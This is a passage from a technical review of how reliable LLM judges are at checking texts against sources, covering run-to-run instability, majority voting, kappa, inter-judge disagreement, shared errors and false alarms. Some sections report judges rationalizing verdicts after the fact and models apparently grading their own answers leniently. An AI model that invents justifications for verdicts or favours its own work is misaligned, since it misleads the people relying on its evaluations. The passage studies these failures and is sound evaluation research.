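| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full study | 100% | 44.6% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Passages | 97.6% | 48.0% | 26.6% |

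Over three runs with the full study, GPT-5's verdicts changed on 23 of the 84 claims. When the runs split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so this corresponds to a flip rate of at least 18%. With selected passages, its verdicts changed on only four claims. A long source may make a judge less stable, but Qwen's results were almost the same with either kind of evidence. Some changes were less serious, since a move from "incorrect" to "not enough information" leaves the claim flagged.

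Claude Opus 4.7 was the most stable judge but missed the most false claims. Given the full study, it never changed its verdict, yet it judged 39% of the false claims correct. Qwen was just as stable when Ghafoor and colleagues gave it no study. It gave the same verdict three times on every claim and called 82% of them incorrect, so stable verdicts needn't depend on the source. The test has no true claims, so it can't measure false alarms, and a judge that called every claim incorrect would have scored perfectly on both stability and accuracy.

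### What a majority vote can settle

The obvious remedy for changing verdicts is to run the judge several times and take the majority. For a claim that the judge flags with probability 0.3, a majority of five runs means at least three flags. The chance of that is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

or about 16%. The table gives the results for other numbers of runs, assuming that the runs are independent.

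| Runs in each vote | Chance that the majority flags the claim | Chance that two such votes disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 42% |
| 3 | 22% | 34% |
| 5 | 16% | 27% |
| 11 | 8% | 14% |

Taking a majority vote over more runs makes the result more likely to match the judge's usual verdict, which here is a pass. If the source supports the claim, five runs reduce the chance of a false alarm from 30% to 16%. But if the source doesn't support it, five runs reduce the chance of catching the error from 30% to 16%, and eleven runs reduce it to 8%. Voting helps on claims that the judge gets right more than half the time and hurts on those that it usually gets wrong.

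In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test, the first kind evidently outweighed the second, because taking the majority verdict of three runs raised balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. That is a modest gain for three times the computation, and Llama with three runs was still far less accurate than Qwen with one.

Yagubyan estimated how many runs a judge needs to reach a stable preference verdict. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 87% of the time. Raising that to 90% took a majority vote over about three runs, and 95% took 11. On the 15 pairs where the verdicts varied most, reaching 90% took 15 runs. These figures don't measure how often the judge is right, because the test compared its verdicts only with its own majority verdict.

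This suggests using extra runs on the claims where the first few disagree, though the first few verdicts can also match by chance. A judge that flags a claim with probability 0.3 will still give three identical verdicts 37% of the time, so the three-run figures from Ghafoor and colleagues probably overstate how consistent the judges were. The same judge will pass the claim five times in a row 17% of the time. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for published results but warns that five runs provide little information about any single item.

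Repeating a run can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the same false claims in all three runs, so a majority vote would pass them too. A vote across several models might catch some of those claims if the models don't make the same mistakes.

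## Different verdicts from different judge models

Two judge models can disagree in two ways. They may rate the same claims as most doubtful but differ in strictness, with one flagging only the worst claims and the other also flagging borderline ones. Or they may flag equally often but flag different claims. The invented figures below, for 100 claims, give an example of each.

| | Judges A and B | Judges A and C |
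|---|---|---|
| Flag rates | 20% and 50% | 20% and 20% |
| Both flag | 20 | 10 |
| Only A flags | 0 | 10 |
| Only the other judge flags | 30 | 10 |
| Both pass | 50 | 70 |
| Raw agreement | 70% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Highest kappa possible at these flag rates | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Kappa is almost the same for both pairs, so it isn't enough on its own to tell which kind of disagreement is present, but the flag rates help. Judge B flags every claim that A flags and 30 more, and with flag rates that far apart, kappa can't exceed 0.40. If B also ranks A's 20 claims as the most doubtful, making B less strict would bring the two into full agreement. Changing the strictness of A or C wouldn't make those two agree, because they disagree about which claims are wrong.

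In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five judges check 400 answers from two small models trained to coach dental hygiene students. A judge flagged an answer if it found something invented or unsupported by the scenario. Granite-4.2-30B flagged 16 answers, Gemma-4-31B 51, Claude Sonnet 5.5 69, Qwen3.8-27B 74 and GPT-6.1 Sol 121.

The number of flags that two judges share follows from these counts and the number of answers on which they disagreed:

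shared flags = (flags by one judge + flags by the other − disagreements) / 2

Claude and GPT disagreed on 78 answers, so both flagged (69 + 121 − 78) / 2 = 56 answers. The table gives the same calculation for two other pairs.

| Judges | Flags | Shared flags | Raw agreement | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 69 and 121 | 56 | 81% | 0.47 | 0.65 |
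| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B | 69 and 74 | 38 | 83% | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Granite-4.2-30B and GPT-6.1 Sol | 16 and 121 | 10 | 71% | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Claude and GPT differed mainly in strictness, since GPT also flagged 56 of the 69 answers that Claude flagged. Claude and Qwen were about equally strict, but each flagged barely half of the answers that the other flagged. Each judge ran only once, so some of this disagreement may come from the variation that a single judge shows between runs.

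A judge's strictness also depends on what it has to decide. GPT flagged the most answers for hallucination, but when the same judges scored faithfulness on a five-step scale, Claude gave both coaching models lower marks than GPT did.

GPT raised 121 flags, 39 of which no other judge confirmed. No expert graded the answers, so nobody knows whether GPT caught errors that the others missed or raised false alarms. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* does include a human review of disagreements between two judges, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave the same verdict on 91% of the news summaries in one dataset and 94% in another. The reviewers examined 57 summaries on which the two models differed and mostly sided with whichever model had flagged the summary. They upheld 44 of Gemini's 50 flags and all seven of GPT-5 Mini's. However, they had read both models' explanations first,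 and a flag that quotes a suspicious phrase may be more persuasive than a pass.

### Why FaithBench and DocScope gave such different results

Published scores for judges range from no better than guessing to close agreement with people. The scores in FaithBench (2024) are at the low end. Bao and colleagues wanted their annotators to work on hard cases, so they first ran five detectors on summaries written by ten models. Two of the detectors were prompted judges, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the other three were specially trained models. A summary counted as challenging if the detectors disagreed about it. They kept passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were challenging, and after removing unsuitable passages they had 660 summaries of 66 passages.

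Measured against the human labels, 12 detectors had balanced accuracy between 45% and 58%. GPT-4 Turbo did best, GPT-4o scored 56%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than guessing.

The selection method makes scores near 50% likely. When five detectors split three to two on a summary, either three are right or two are, so their average accuracy on that summary is 60% or 40%. Detectors that had no part in the selection did little better, presumably because summaries that are hard for some detectors tend to be hard for others. GPT-4o averaged between 73% and 77% in the tests by Tamber and colleagues on four sets of summaries, so its FaithBench score is a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary text. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings of models and detectors apply only to challenging summaries.

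Judges did much better in *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026), which had models answer questions about PDF documents averaging 51 pages and cite the evidence for each statement. Human annotators had written down the facts needed for each answer. A judge then decided whether the model's cited statements supported each fact, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the majority verdict of human annotators.

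| Judge | Accuracy | Kappa with human majority | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 0.77 | 1.6 cents |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.5% | 0.78 | 0.08 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.3% | 0.78 | 3.2 cents |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.7% | 0.79 | 3.2 cents |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.4% | 0.88 | 0.2 cents |

The most accurate judge cost about a fifteenth as much as the two most expensive ones. The other four had nearly identical scores but could still have given different verdicts. Two judges that are each right 91% of the time can disagree on up to 18% of the items if they make their mistakes on different items.

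The two benchmarks report different measures, but a balanced accuracy of 50% corresponds to a kappa of 0, so the gap between their results is large. Part of the gap arises because FaithBench consists mostly of cases on which detectors had already disagreed, while DocScope's facts are those needed to answer its questions.

The tasks also differ. A FaithBench judge had to read a passage and a whole summary and find any error in the summary. A DocScope judge compared a short fact with the sentence, list item or table row just before a citation, without seeing the long document. Its prompt had eight numbered rules and five worked examples, and instructed the judge to withhold approval when support was unclear. The high kappas therefore show that current models can match short statements under detailed rules, but not how well the same models would check a claim against 51 pages.

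Newer models probably also explain some of the gap. GPT-5 reached 82.5% balanced accuracy on VeriGray, which pairs FaithBench's source documents with different summaries, but that test left out the disputed sentences. Nobody has run the same judges on both FaithBench and DocScope, so how much each cause contributes is unknown.

DocScope's human annotators agreed with one another less closely (Krippendorff's alpha 0.61) than the judges agreed with the human majority. A majority vote removes many of the individual annotators' mistakes, so this doesn't mean the judges are better than people at the task.

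### Raw agreement, kappa and the choice of benchmark

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) used about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges to test how much a judge's ranking depends on the benchmark and the measure. The judges picked the better of two answers based on general quality, so the figures don't carry over directly to checking a text against a source.

On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons judged by people, every judge's raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and agreed with people 84.9% of the time. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, and about 10 on RewardBench, a set of preferred and rejected answers.

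Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance explains only part of it on MT-Bench. The judge can choose either answer or declare a tie, so agreement by chance is about one third, and a raw agreement of 84.9% would give

kappa = (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

The rest probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that the human annotator called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, Gemini's raw agreement on all the comparisons would be about 67%. A claim that a judge "agrees with people 85% of the time" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which items the figure leaves out and how much agreement chance would produce.

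The judges' ranking also changed from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Some of this movement means little, because the kappas on MT-Bench all lay between 0.38 and 0.51, so small differences could change the order. The choice of judge mattered much more on JudgeBench, where the kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. JudgeBench measures objective correctness, which is closer to factual consistency than the preferences measured by MT-Bench.

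Repeatability was a poor guide to accuracy. Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts of the 17 judges whose repeatability Norman and colleagues tested, but its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29. It also changed its verdict on 37% of the JudgeBench pairs when the two answers appeared in the opposite order.

### Whether a new judge changes the ranking of systems

A leaderboard normally uses the same judge for every system, but a strict judge can still raise some systems' error rates more than others, because some systems make more borderline claims, as GPT-5 did on VeriGray. Two judges can therefore rank the systems differently even if they rank all the claims in the same order.

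Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, found a case where changing the judge removed a difference between two systems. The systems, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, answered three-part questions using reference material that often covered only some of the parts. A good answer would use the material where it applied and admit the gaps. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 both judged the same 150 answers from each system.

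| | Haiku 4.5 as judge | Sonnet 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Parts handled correctly: Haiku's answers | 54% | 30% |
| Parts handled correctly: Llama's answers | 44% | 32% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported addition: Haiku's answers | 25% | 56% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported addition: Llama's answers | 26% | 41% |

Haiku's answers led by ten percentage points when Haiku was the judge but trailed by two when Sonnet was, a gap well within the margin of error. The ten-point lead was also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 to 19 points.

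Sonnet found more unsupported additions than Haiku did in both systems' answers, but the difference was about twice as large for Haiku's own answers. Haiku may have judged its own writing more leniently, but the two systems also write differently, and Mohammadi couldn't separate these explanations. In a separate set of answers, from systems told to use only the material, many of the disputed cases involved small exaggerations, such as changing "most programmes require 6.5" to "programmes require 6.5". Mohammadi labelled 30 parts of those answers by hand and agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22, which is too close to show which judge was better.

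In the dental hygiene study, all five judges flagged more answers from the same coaching model, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the judge. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it was 17.5 percentage points. With the other four, it was between 1 and 3.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. A reader who saw only GPT-6.1 Sol's results would think that model was clearly worse.

Changing the judge can also alter many verdicts while barely affecting a ranking based on them. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compares two judges on HalluLens, a hallucination benchmark, using each to rank methods for predicting when a model will hallucinate. The correlations between the two judges' rankings were between 0.91 and 0.995, where 1 means the same order. Yet on long answers by one model, Mistral 7B, the judges gave the same verdict only 72% of the time.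 Both had received the same claims and evidence, so the disagreement arose when they checked the claims.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for faithfulness scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78% of the answers on the same side of the midpoint, but kappa was only 0.35. The study therefore reports differences and rankings instead of absolute scores. This is sensible, although Mohammadi's result shows that differences can also depend on the judge.

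Outside factual consistency, results range from very unstable to almost perfectly stable when the judge changes. Han (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems. People had already voted on these pairs. Kendall's tau between a judge's ranking of the systems and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 means the rankings are identical and values around 0 mean they are unrelated. Checking a conclusion with a second cheap judge from another provider made it more reliable, but mainly by filtering out the conclusions of one poor judge.

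Verdicts changed much less between judge models in two studies with more tightly defined grading. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, judges marked items on a checklist as passed or failed. A DeepSeek judge passed 8,110 of 9,874 items, and a Qwen judge failed only 67 of those 8,110. The two judges' rankings of seven agents had a correlation of 0.96. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 99.6% of verdicts (kappa 0.99) when grading answers to cybersecurity tests. The difference may arise because a judge has less to interpret when it grades against a checklist or a fixed answer than when it must decide what a source supports.

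### When judges agree and are wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether agreement among several models is a good reason to trust a verdict when there are no human labels. The models answered hard four-option science questions rather than checking texts against sources.

Consistency across repeated runs was a weak sign that a model's answer was correct. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 40 of 50 runs, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

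Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 wrong, and on ten of those they chose the same wrong option. Their general preferences for particular options would alone have produced about five such matches. The result was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but for Claude Opus 4.7 the extra matches could have been due to chance. There were six questions that all four models got wrong. A few of the questions may have had wrong official answers, which would make correct models look as if they shared an error.

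Shared errors are even harder to notice in factual-consistency checks where a judge can only flag or pass each claim. With only two possible verdicts, two judges that are both wrong about a claim always give the same verdict.

Suppose each judge misses 20% of unsupported claims. If the misses are independent, two judges both miss 4% and three all miss 0.8%. Now suppose every judge misses the same 10% of claims, perhaps because they state something true that the source doesn't contain, and the remaining misses are independent. Two judges then both miss about 11% and three all miss just over 10%, and adding more judges can't bring the figure below 10%.

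Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect on a task close to consistency checking. Nine judges from seven model families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs in the main test had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

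effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. In about half of the mistakes on those pairs, the judge saw a contradiction where most people saw none. Differences in difficulty between the pairs explained little of the panel's shortfall.

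Using different kinds of models as judges doesn't necessarily prevent them from making the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges choosing between pairs of answers provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. It found that varying the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

Verdicts are still more reliable when the judges agree. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 290 of them, or 91%. On the other 681 pairs, the majority verdict was right only about 63% of the time. However, the 29 unanimous verdicts that were wrong could not be identified from the votes alone.

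## Errors reported that are not in the text

Votes alone don't show which flags are wrong. But judges often describe the error behind a flag, and when a person looks for that error in the two texts, sometimes it isn't there. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a short source about a space mission. In the source, a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the Hayabusa2 probe touched down, gathered material and "later returned the samples to Earth". According to the summary, which is entirely correct, a Japanese spacecraft called Hayabusa2 collected samples from an asteroid and "has returned" them to Earth for research.

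A judge can still find fault with this summary by misreading the source, for example by reporting that the source never mentions the samples' return. It can also misread the summary. In another example, the judge takes "has returned" to mean that the landing was recent and flags the summary because the source gives no date. A judge can also treat an omission as a contradiction and flag the summary for not mentioning that the mission was a major achievement.

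A judge may also commit to a verdict and then write a justification for it. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, inspected labels that a judge had produced to train a hallucination detector. The judge had flagged "Cooking spray for the baking sheet" in an answer based on a recipe. Its explanation, which came after the list of flagged phrases, was that the recipe mentions butter-flavored cooking spray but "does not specify it as an ingredient". The judge thus acknowledged that the spray is in the source, then raised a different objection. It looks as if the judge was justifying a decision it had already made, although it may have misread the recipe.

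### How many of the reported errors are real

Most tests of judges score only the verdict, but Peisakhovsky and colleagues scored the reported errors themselves. Their benchmark, FINAL, has 1,405 summaries and a description of each of the 2,131 errors. About a fifth of the summaries contain no errors. Four models from 2024 had to list every error in each summary, and GPT-4o then matched their lists against the annotators' descriptions. The researchers checked this matching against human matching and found it accurate.

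Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finding 67% of the annotated errors, and 66% of the errors it reported matched the annotators' list. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B found 51% to 54% of the annotated errors, and 59% to 68% of their reports matched the list. So at least three in ten of each model's reports counted as wrong, though some of these were second reports of the same error.

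Summaries without errors drew more than their share of false reports. When the researchers left those summaries out, Claude's precision rose from 66% to 75%, while its recall stayed the same. The number of false reports for each real error found is

false reports per real error = 1 / precision − 1

which gives 0.52 for all the summaries and 0.33 for the flawed ones alone. About a third of the false reports therefore came from the error-free fifth of the summaries. That works out at nearly one false report per error-free summary, compared with about 0.4 per flawed one.

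Asking a judge to list errors may lead it to report some that don't exist. Judges in the same study were stricter when they had to list errors than when they only had to decide whether a summary contained any. When the researchers told the judges, truthfully, that a summary contained errors, GPT-4o's precision fell from 77% to 70%, while its recall rose from 51% to 55%. Gemini's precision fell from 72% to 64% with no gain in recall, and Claude's results didn't change. Asking a judge to suggest fixes also implies that there are errors.

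Judges also flagged many correct texts in a test on mathematics. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) used 450 solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. "Faithfulness" here means that each step follows from the ones before it, since the task has no source text. A model rewrote one step in each solution so that it no longer followed. Judges received both the altered and the unaltered solutions and had to identify the first faulty step or report that there was none. In a separate test, they saw a single step with the steps before it and decided whether it followed.

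| Judge | Correct single steps flagged | Unaltered solutions flagged | Altered solutions flagged | Altered step correctly picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 54.9% | 89.3% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6% | 49.3% | 88.4% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 10.4% | 40.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% |

The judges reported a faulty step in 40% to 55% of the unaltered solutions, partly because the solutions were long, with a median of 13 steps. If GPT-4.1 had flagged each correct step independently at its single-step rate of 11.4%, it would have flagged about 79% of 13-step solutions. Its actual rate across all the unaltered solutions was 55%, so seeing the whole solution didn't make it more likely to flag any given step.

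The last two columns show that a judge can reach the right verdict but report an error in the wrong place. GPT-4.1 flagged 89% of the altered solutions but picked the altered step in only 58%. In the other 32%, it picked the wrong step. A benchmark that scored only verdicts would count these cases as successes, but someone using the report to correct the solution would change the wrong step. On average, all three judges picked a step that came too early. This matters because people had approved the steps before the altered one, whereas later steps may be wrong as a result of the alteration.

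Mittal and Arike used a single prompt for each task and warn that better prompts might remove some of these failures. The rates were also measured on mathematics, so they can't be used as estimates of the false-alarm rate of a judge that compares a summary with an article.

### What the judges misread

Peisakhovsky and colleagues read 100 false reports from each of the four models to find out what kinds of mistakes caused them. The two most common were missed deductions and omissions. In a missed deduction, the source supports the claim, but the judge fails to connect the two statements that show this. For example, a judge may report an error in a claim that Hayabusa2 is Japanese because the source mentions a Japanese spacecraft in one sentence and names the probe in a later one.

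The reports of omissions are more surprising, because the prompts included an instruction to ignore omissions. Other false reports came from an overly literal reading. For example, a judge marked "spacecraft" as an error where the source has "probe".

The researchers also read 150 missed errors from each model and found a different main cause. For GPT-4o, 102 of the 150 were true details that the source didn't contain. The asteroid's name, Ryugu, would be one example. When the researchers replaced such details with false ones of the same kind, such as a different British city for the site of a protest, GPT-4o caught 88% of them. The source supported neither version, so GPT-4o probably passed the true details because of its own knowledge.

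Bar-Shalom and colleagues found a similar mixture of correct and incorrect flags. Their judge, the open model Qwen2.5-32B, marked unsupported phrases in news summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of businesses based on structured records. The researchers inspected 30 texts of each kind, which contained 220 flagged phrases in all. A clear majority of the flags were right. The judge's main type of mistake was the false alarm, and clear misses were rare.

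These false alarms were mainly in the answers and the business descriptions. The judge flagged nothing in 17 of the 30 summaries, but it flagged at least one phrase in every business description and in all but two of the answers. In the description of a restaurant called Pizza Mizza, it flagged "located in Santa Barbara, CA" on the grounds that the address field was empty, but the record's city field contained "Santa Barbara". In another case it flagged a price of $14 that appeared in a customer review. It also flagged the phrase "While the passage doesn't provide specific details," which makes no factual claim about the subject.

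The answers and descriptions are long and full of small details, so a judge has many more chances to overlook something. The researchers didn't publish a count of the false alarms, so the judge's precision is unknown.

Judges that check computer code can misread the text even more obviously. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models whether Java and Python functions met a written description. They determined the correct answers by running each function through a set of tests. The description roughly corresponds to the source, and the function to the text being judged.

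Crupi and colleagues read 15 cases from each model in which the judge had rejected a function that passed its tests. In a third of these, the judge had made up the fault, either by criticising statements that weren't in the function or by reporting a requirement as missing when the function met it. In another 19%, the judge had misunderstood the code. The researchers call all such wrongful rejections "false negatives" because they count a pass as the positive outcome.

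The share of one third comes from about 120 cases, many of them from small models that were almost useless as judges. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, is also old now. It rejected 28% of the Java functions that passed their tests and 54% of the Python ones. It rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, even though all of them passed their tests.

Crupi and colleagues then tested whether correct verdicts depended on what the code does. They took 332 functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had rightly passed and changed each one without altering its behaviour, for example by renaming a variable or replacing one type of loop with another. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the changed Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. The researchers didn't test the unchanged functions again, so some of these rejections may be ordinary variation between runs. When the researchers introduced a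 bug instead, both models rejected at least 88% of the functions.

### Reasons that come after the verdict

An explanation helps expose a false alarm only if it is related to the verdict. In the LEMON data, the judge first listed phrases as unsupported and then explained its choices. In one case, it listed the phrase "The magazine issued an apology" from a summary of a story about the magazine *Rolling Stone*. It then wrote in its explanation that the source supported the phrase, "so it is not a hallucination". The software that collected the labels read only the list, so the false alarm stayed in the data.

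Bar-Shalom and colleagues estimated that the judge had openly retracted its flag on 49 of 2,967 flagged phrases, or 1.7%. These cases are a small part of the problem, and software that read the whole output could remove them. They also show that a judge doesn't always keep its first verdict. The figure doesn't include cases like the cooking spray, where the judge kept a wrong flag and gave a reason for it.

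Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, designed a test for this kind of after-the-fact justification, which they call rationalization. Their judges chose the better of two summaries, so the test concerns preference and not agreement with a source. The idea is to keep the texts fixed and change something that shouldn't matter. In most of the experiments, a single model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. One carried a label attributing it to a language model, and the other a label attributing it to older software that copies sentences from the source. A judge that relies on the texts should satisfy

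Pr(verdict | texts, labels) = Pr(verdict | texts)

so that changing the labels has no effect on the chance of any verdict.

The study compared verdicts given without labels, with correct labels, with swapped labels and with meaningless badges. In one condition, the judge gave a verdict and an explanation with the labels swapped, then saw the correct labels. Although the texts were the same, five small open models changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases and wrote explanations for the new ones. Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made little difference.

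In another procedure, which worked much better, the judge wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations, before giving any verdict. It could not change these notes later and had to base its scores on them alone. Only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed after the reveal. Part of that stability comes from the procedure itself, since fixed notes leave a judge little reason to change its scores.

The high rates under the ordinary prompt may overstate the effect of the labels. Some models may change a verdict just because they are asked again, and the test has no condition that measures this. When the ordinary prompt showed swapped labels from the start, the verdicts barely moved in the direction the labels favoured, which is hard to explain if labels alone caused most of the later changes. The summaries were also nearly equal in quality, so neither verdict was much worse than the other. Still, Tapwal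 and colleagues found that the judges could produce an explanation for either verdict on the same pair of texts. A fluent reason for a flag is therefore weak evidence that the flag is right, and someone has to check the flag against the source.

### Apparent false alarms that were real errors

When people check, they sometimes find that the judge is right and the label is wrong. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, provide the strongest evidence of this. They took 300 questions with source passages and had a model change one fact essential to the answer wherever it appeared in the passages. In one set of passages, for example, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became a 35% rise. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions from the altered passages. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without being told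 which fact had changed.

An answer that repeated the 35% figure was wrong according to the original passages, so a judge should flag it. Any flag on an answer that avoided the altered fact counted as a false alarm. Across the 275 questions that passed every quality check, the judges raised 209 false alarms in 1,087 verdicts, an apparent rate of 19%.

But the judges were told to flag any factual error, and an answer can avoid the altered fact and still get something else wrong. One question was about how recent changes by the SEC, the US securities regulator, had affected the way companies report leases. GPT-5.4's answer avoided the altered fact but connected the SEC's changes with a lease-accounting rule. According to the passages, that rule came from a different body, the FASB, which sets accounting standards. Grok was right to flag the answer, but under the label this counted as a false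 alarm.

A human reviewer examined 25 of the apparent false alarms and confirmed none of them. In 22 cases, the judge had found a real error that the label didn't cover. In two, the label was wrong about whether the answer had adopted the altered fact, and one case was unclear.

With only 25 cases, the review can't rule out that about 11% of the apparent false alarms were really false. If that share were false, the chance of finding none among 25 would be about 5% (0.89^25). If the unclear case counts as a false alarm, the upper limit rises from 11% to about 18%. Both limits assume a random sample, but Selvam and Ghosh chose cases to cover different kinds of answer and different pairs of models. They also relied on one reviewer, who applied a strict standard.

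The design of the experiment produced many of the disputed flags. Of the 209 apparent false alarms, 176 were on responses that refused to answer, found the evidence insufficient or reported that it was inconsistent. A model working from altered passages may be right to report a conflict, even if the original passages contain none. In ordinary use, the writer and the judge usually see the same passages, so this mismatch would seldom arise. The judges raised no flags in the 42 verdicts on answers that gave the original, correct fact.

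A rough correction based on the review could lower the false-alarm rate from an apparent 19% to about 3%. It assumes that only 12% of the 209 alarms, or about 25, were actually false and that all 878 passes were right, which gives a rate of 25 / (25 + 878). The second assumption fits the reviewer's finding of no missed errors in a sample of 31 passes.

The review also affects the answer to the study's main question, whether models judge their own answers leniently. All three models judged each answer, so Selvam and Ghosh could compare verdicts on identical text. Models were about as likely as the other judges to catch the altered fact in their own answers. When their own answers avoided the altered fact, they flagged them less often than the other judges did, by 4.3 percentage points. Selvam and Ghosh attribute this gap to the mismatch between the label and the judges' task. However, if most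 of the other judges' flags were right, a model that raised fewer was probably missing real errors in its own work, which would be a mild form of leniency.

Labels can be just as incomplete in ordinary benchmarks. Peisakhovsky and colleagues started with 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled consistent. They had GPT-4o suggest as many possible errors as it could, and then checked the suggestions themselves. They confirmed errors in 128 of the summaries and set aside another 88 because they couldn't decide whether those contained errors. That left 284 in the benchmark as free of errors.

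Undetected errors of this kind raise the published false-alarm rate of any judge that finds them. If a share u of the texts labelled clean contains an error, then

apparent false-alarm rate = (1 − u) × f + u × c

where f is the judge's rate of flags on texts that really are clean and c is the share of the mislabelled texts that it flags. In the 500 summaries, u was at least 128 / 500, or 26%. A perfect judge of clean texts, with f = 0, would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 18% if it caught 70% of the undetected errors. If it caught 90% of them, its apparent rate would rise to 23%. The better judge would look worse.

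Rereading the flagged items is the obvious remedy, but a reviewer who sees the judge's explanation may accept an error that isn't there, as readers of stories have done. Reviewing only flagged texts also can't uncover errors that both the judge and the original annotators missed, so the judge's recall will look better than it is.

The results of such reviews differ widely. Zhang and colleagues confirmed most of the flags they rechecked on sentences labelled faithful. Bar-Shalom and colleagues found clear false alarms when they read their judge's labels, and Crupi and colleagues found only a few apparent wrongful rejections in which the judge was right and the tests were wrong. These last two studies used older and mostly weaker models than Selvam and Ghosh did, and the tasks differed, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from better judges. Mittal and Arike didn't report a second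 review of the unaltered solutions that their judges flagged, so their rates of 40% to 55% are best read as upper limits. Some of the flagged steps may contain flaws that the annotators missed.

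## Judging summaries of fiction and continuity within stories

Reviewing a flag is harder when the source is a work of fiction, because a fiction writer can mislead readers on purpose. In one short story, a girl says "I'll see you tomorrow" to a stray terrier with such feeling that the dog takes the last word for its name. A model's summary called the animal "a small terrier named Tomorrow". A check that reads the story literally would pass this summary, because one sentence supports the name. But that sentence reports what the dog believes, and the reader is meant to see that the dog is wrong.

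Fiction also leaves readers to infer events, sometimes until the last lines. In another story, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine and says her heart is his. He then stabs her, cuts out her heart and puts it on a plate. One summary said he dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day, and the people who checked it sentence by sentence missed the mistake.

Some stories leave events unexplained. In one, a beam of light lifts a man into the night sky, and the author mentions strange figures without calling them aliens. A summary saying that aliens abduct the man gives the natural reading, but other readings are possible. Unlike a claim that relies on outside knowledge, this one can't be settled by checking a reference page.

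### Three sets of human labels for the same summaries

All three examples come from *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), a dataset built from 32 amateur stories posted on Reddit, which average fewer than 800 words. Three models summarised each story, giving 96 summaries. The models ranged from OpenAI's Davinci-3 to GPT-4 and Claude 3.

How many summaries passed depended heavily on who checked them. In a trial, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, accepted 97% of the summaries. Freelancers hired through Upwork accepted 64%, and the researchers accepted 45%.

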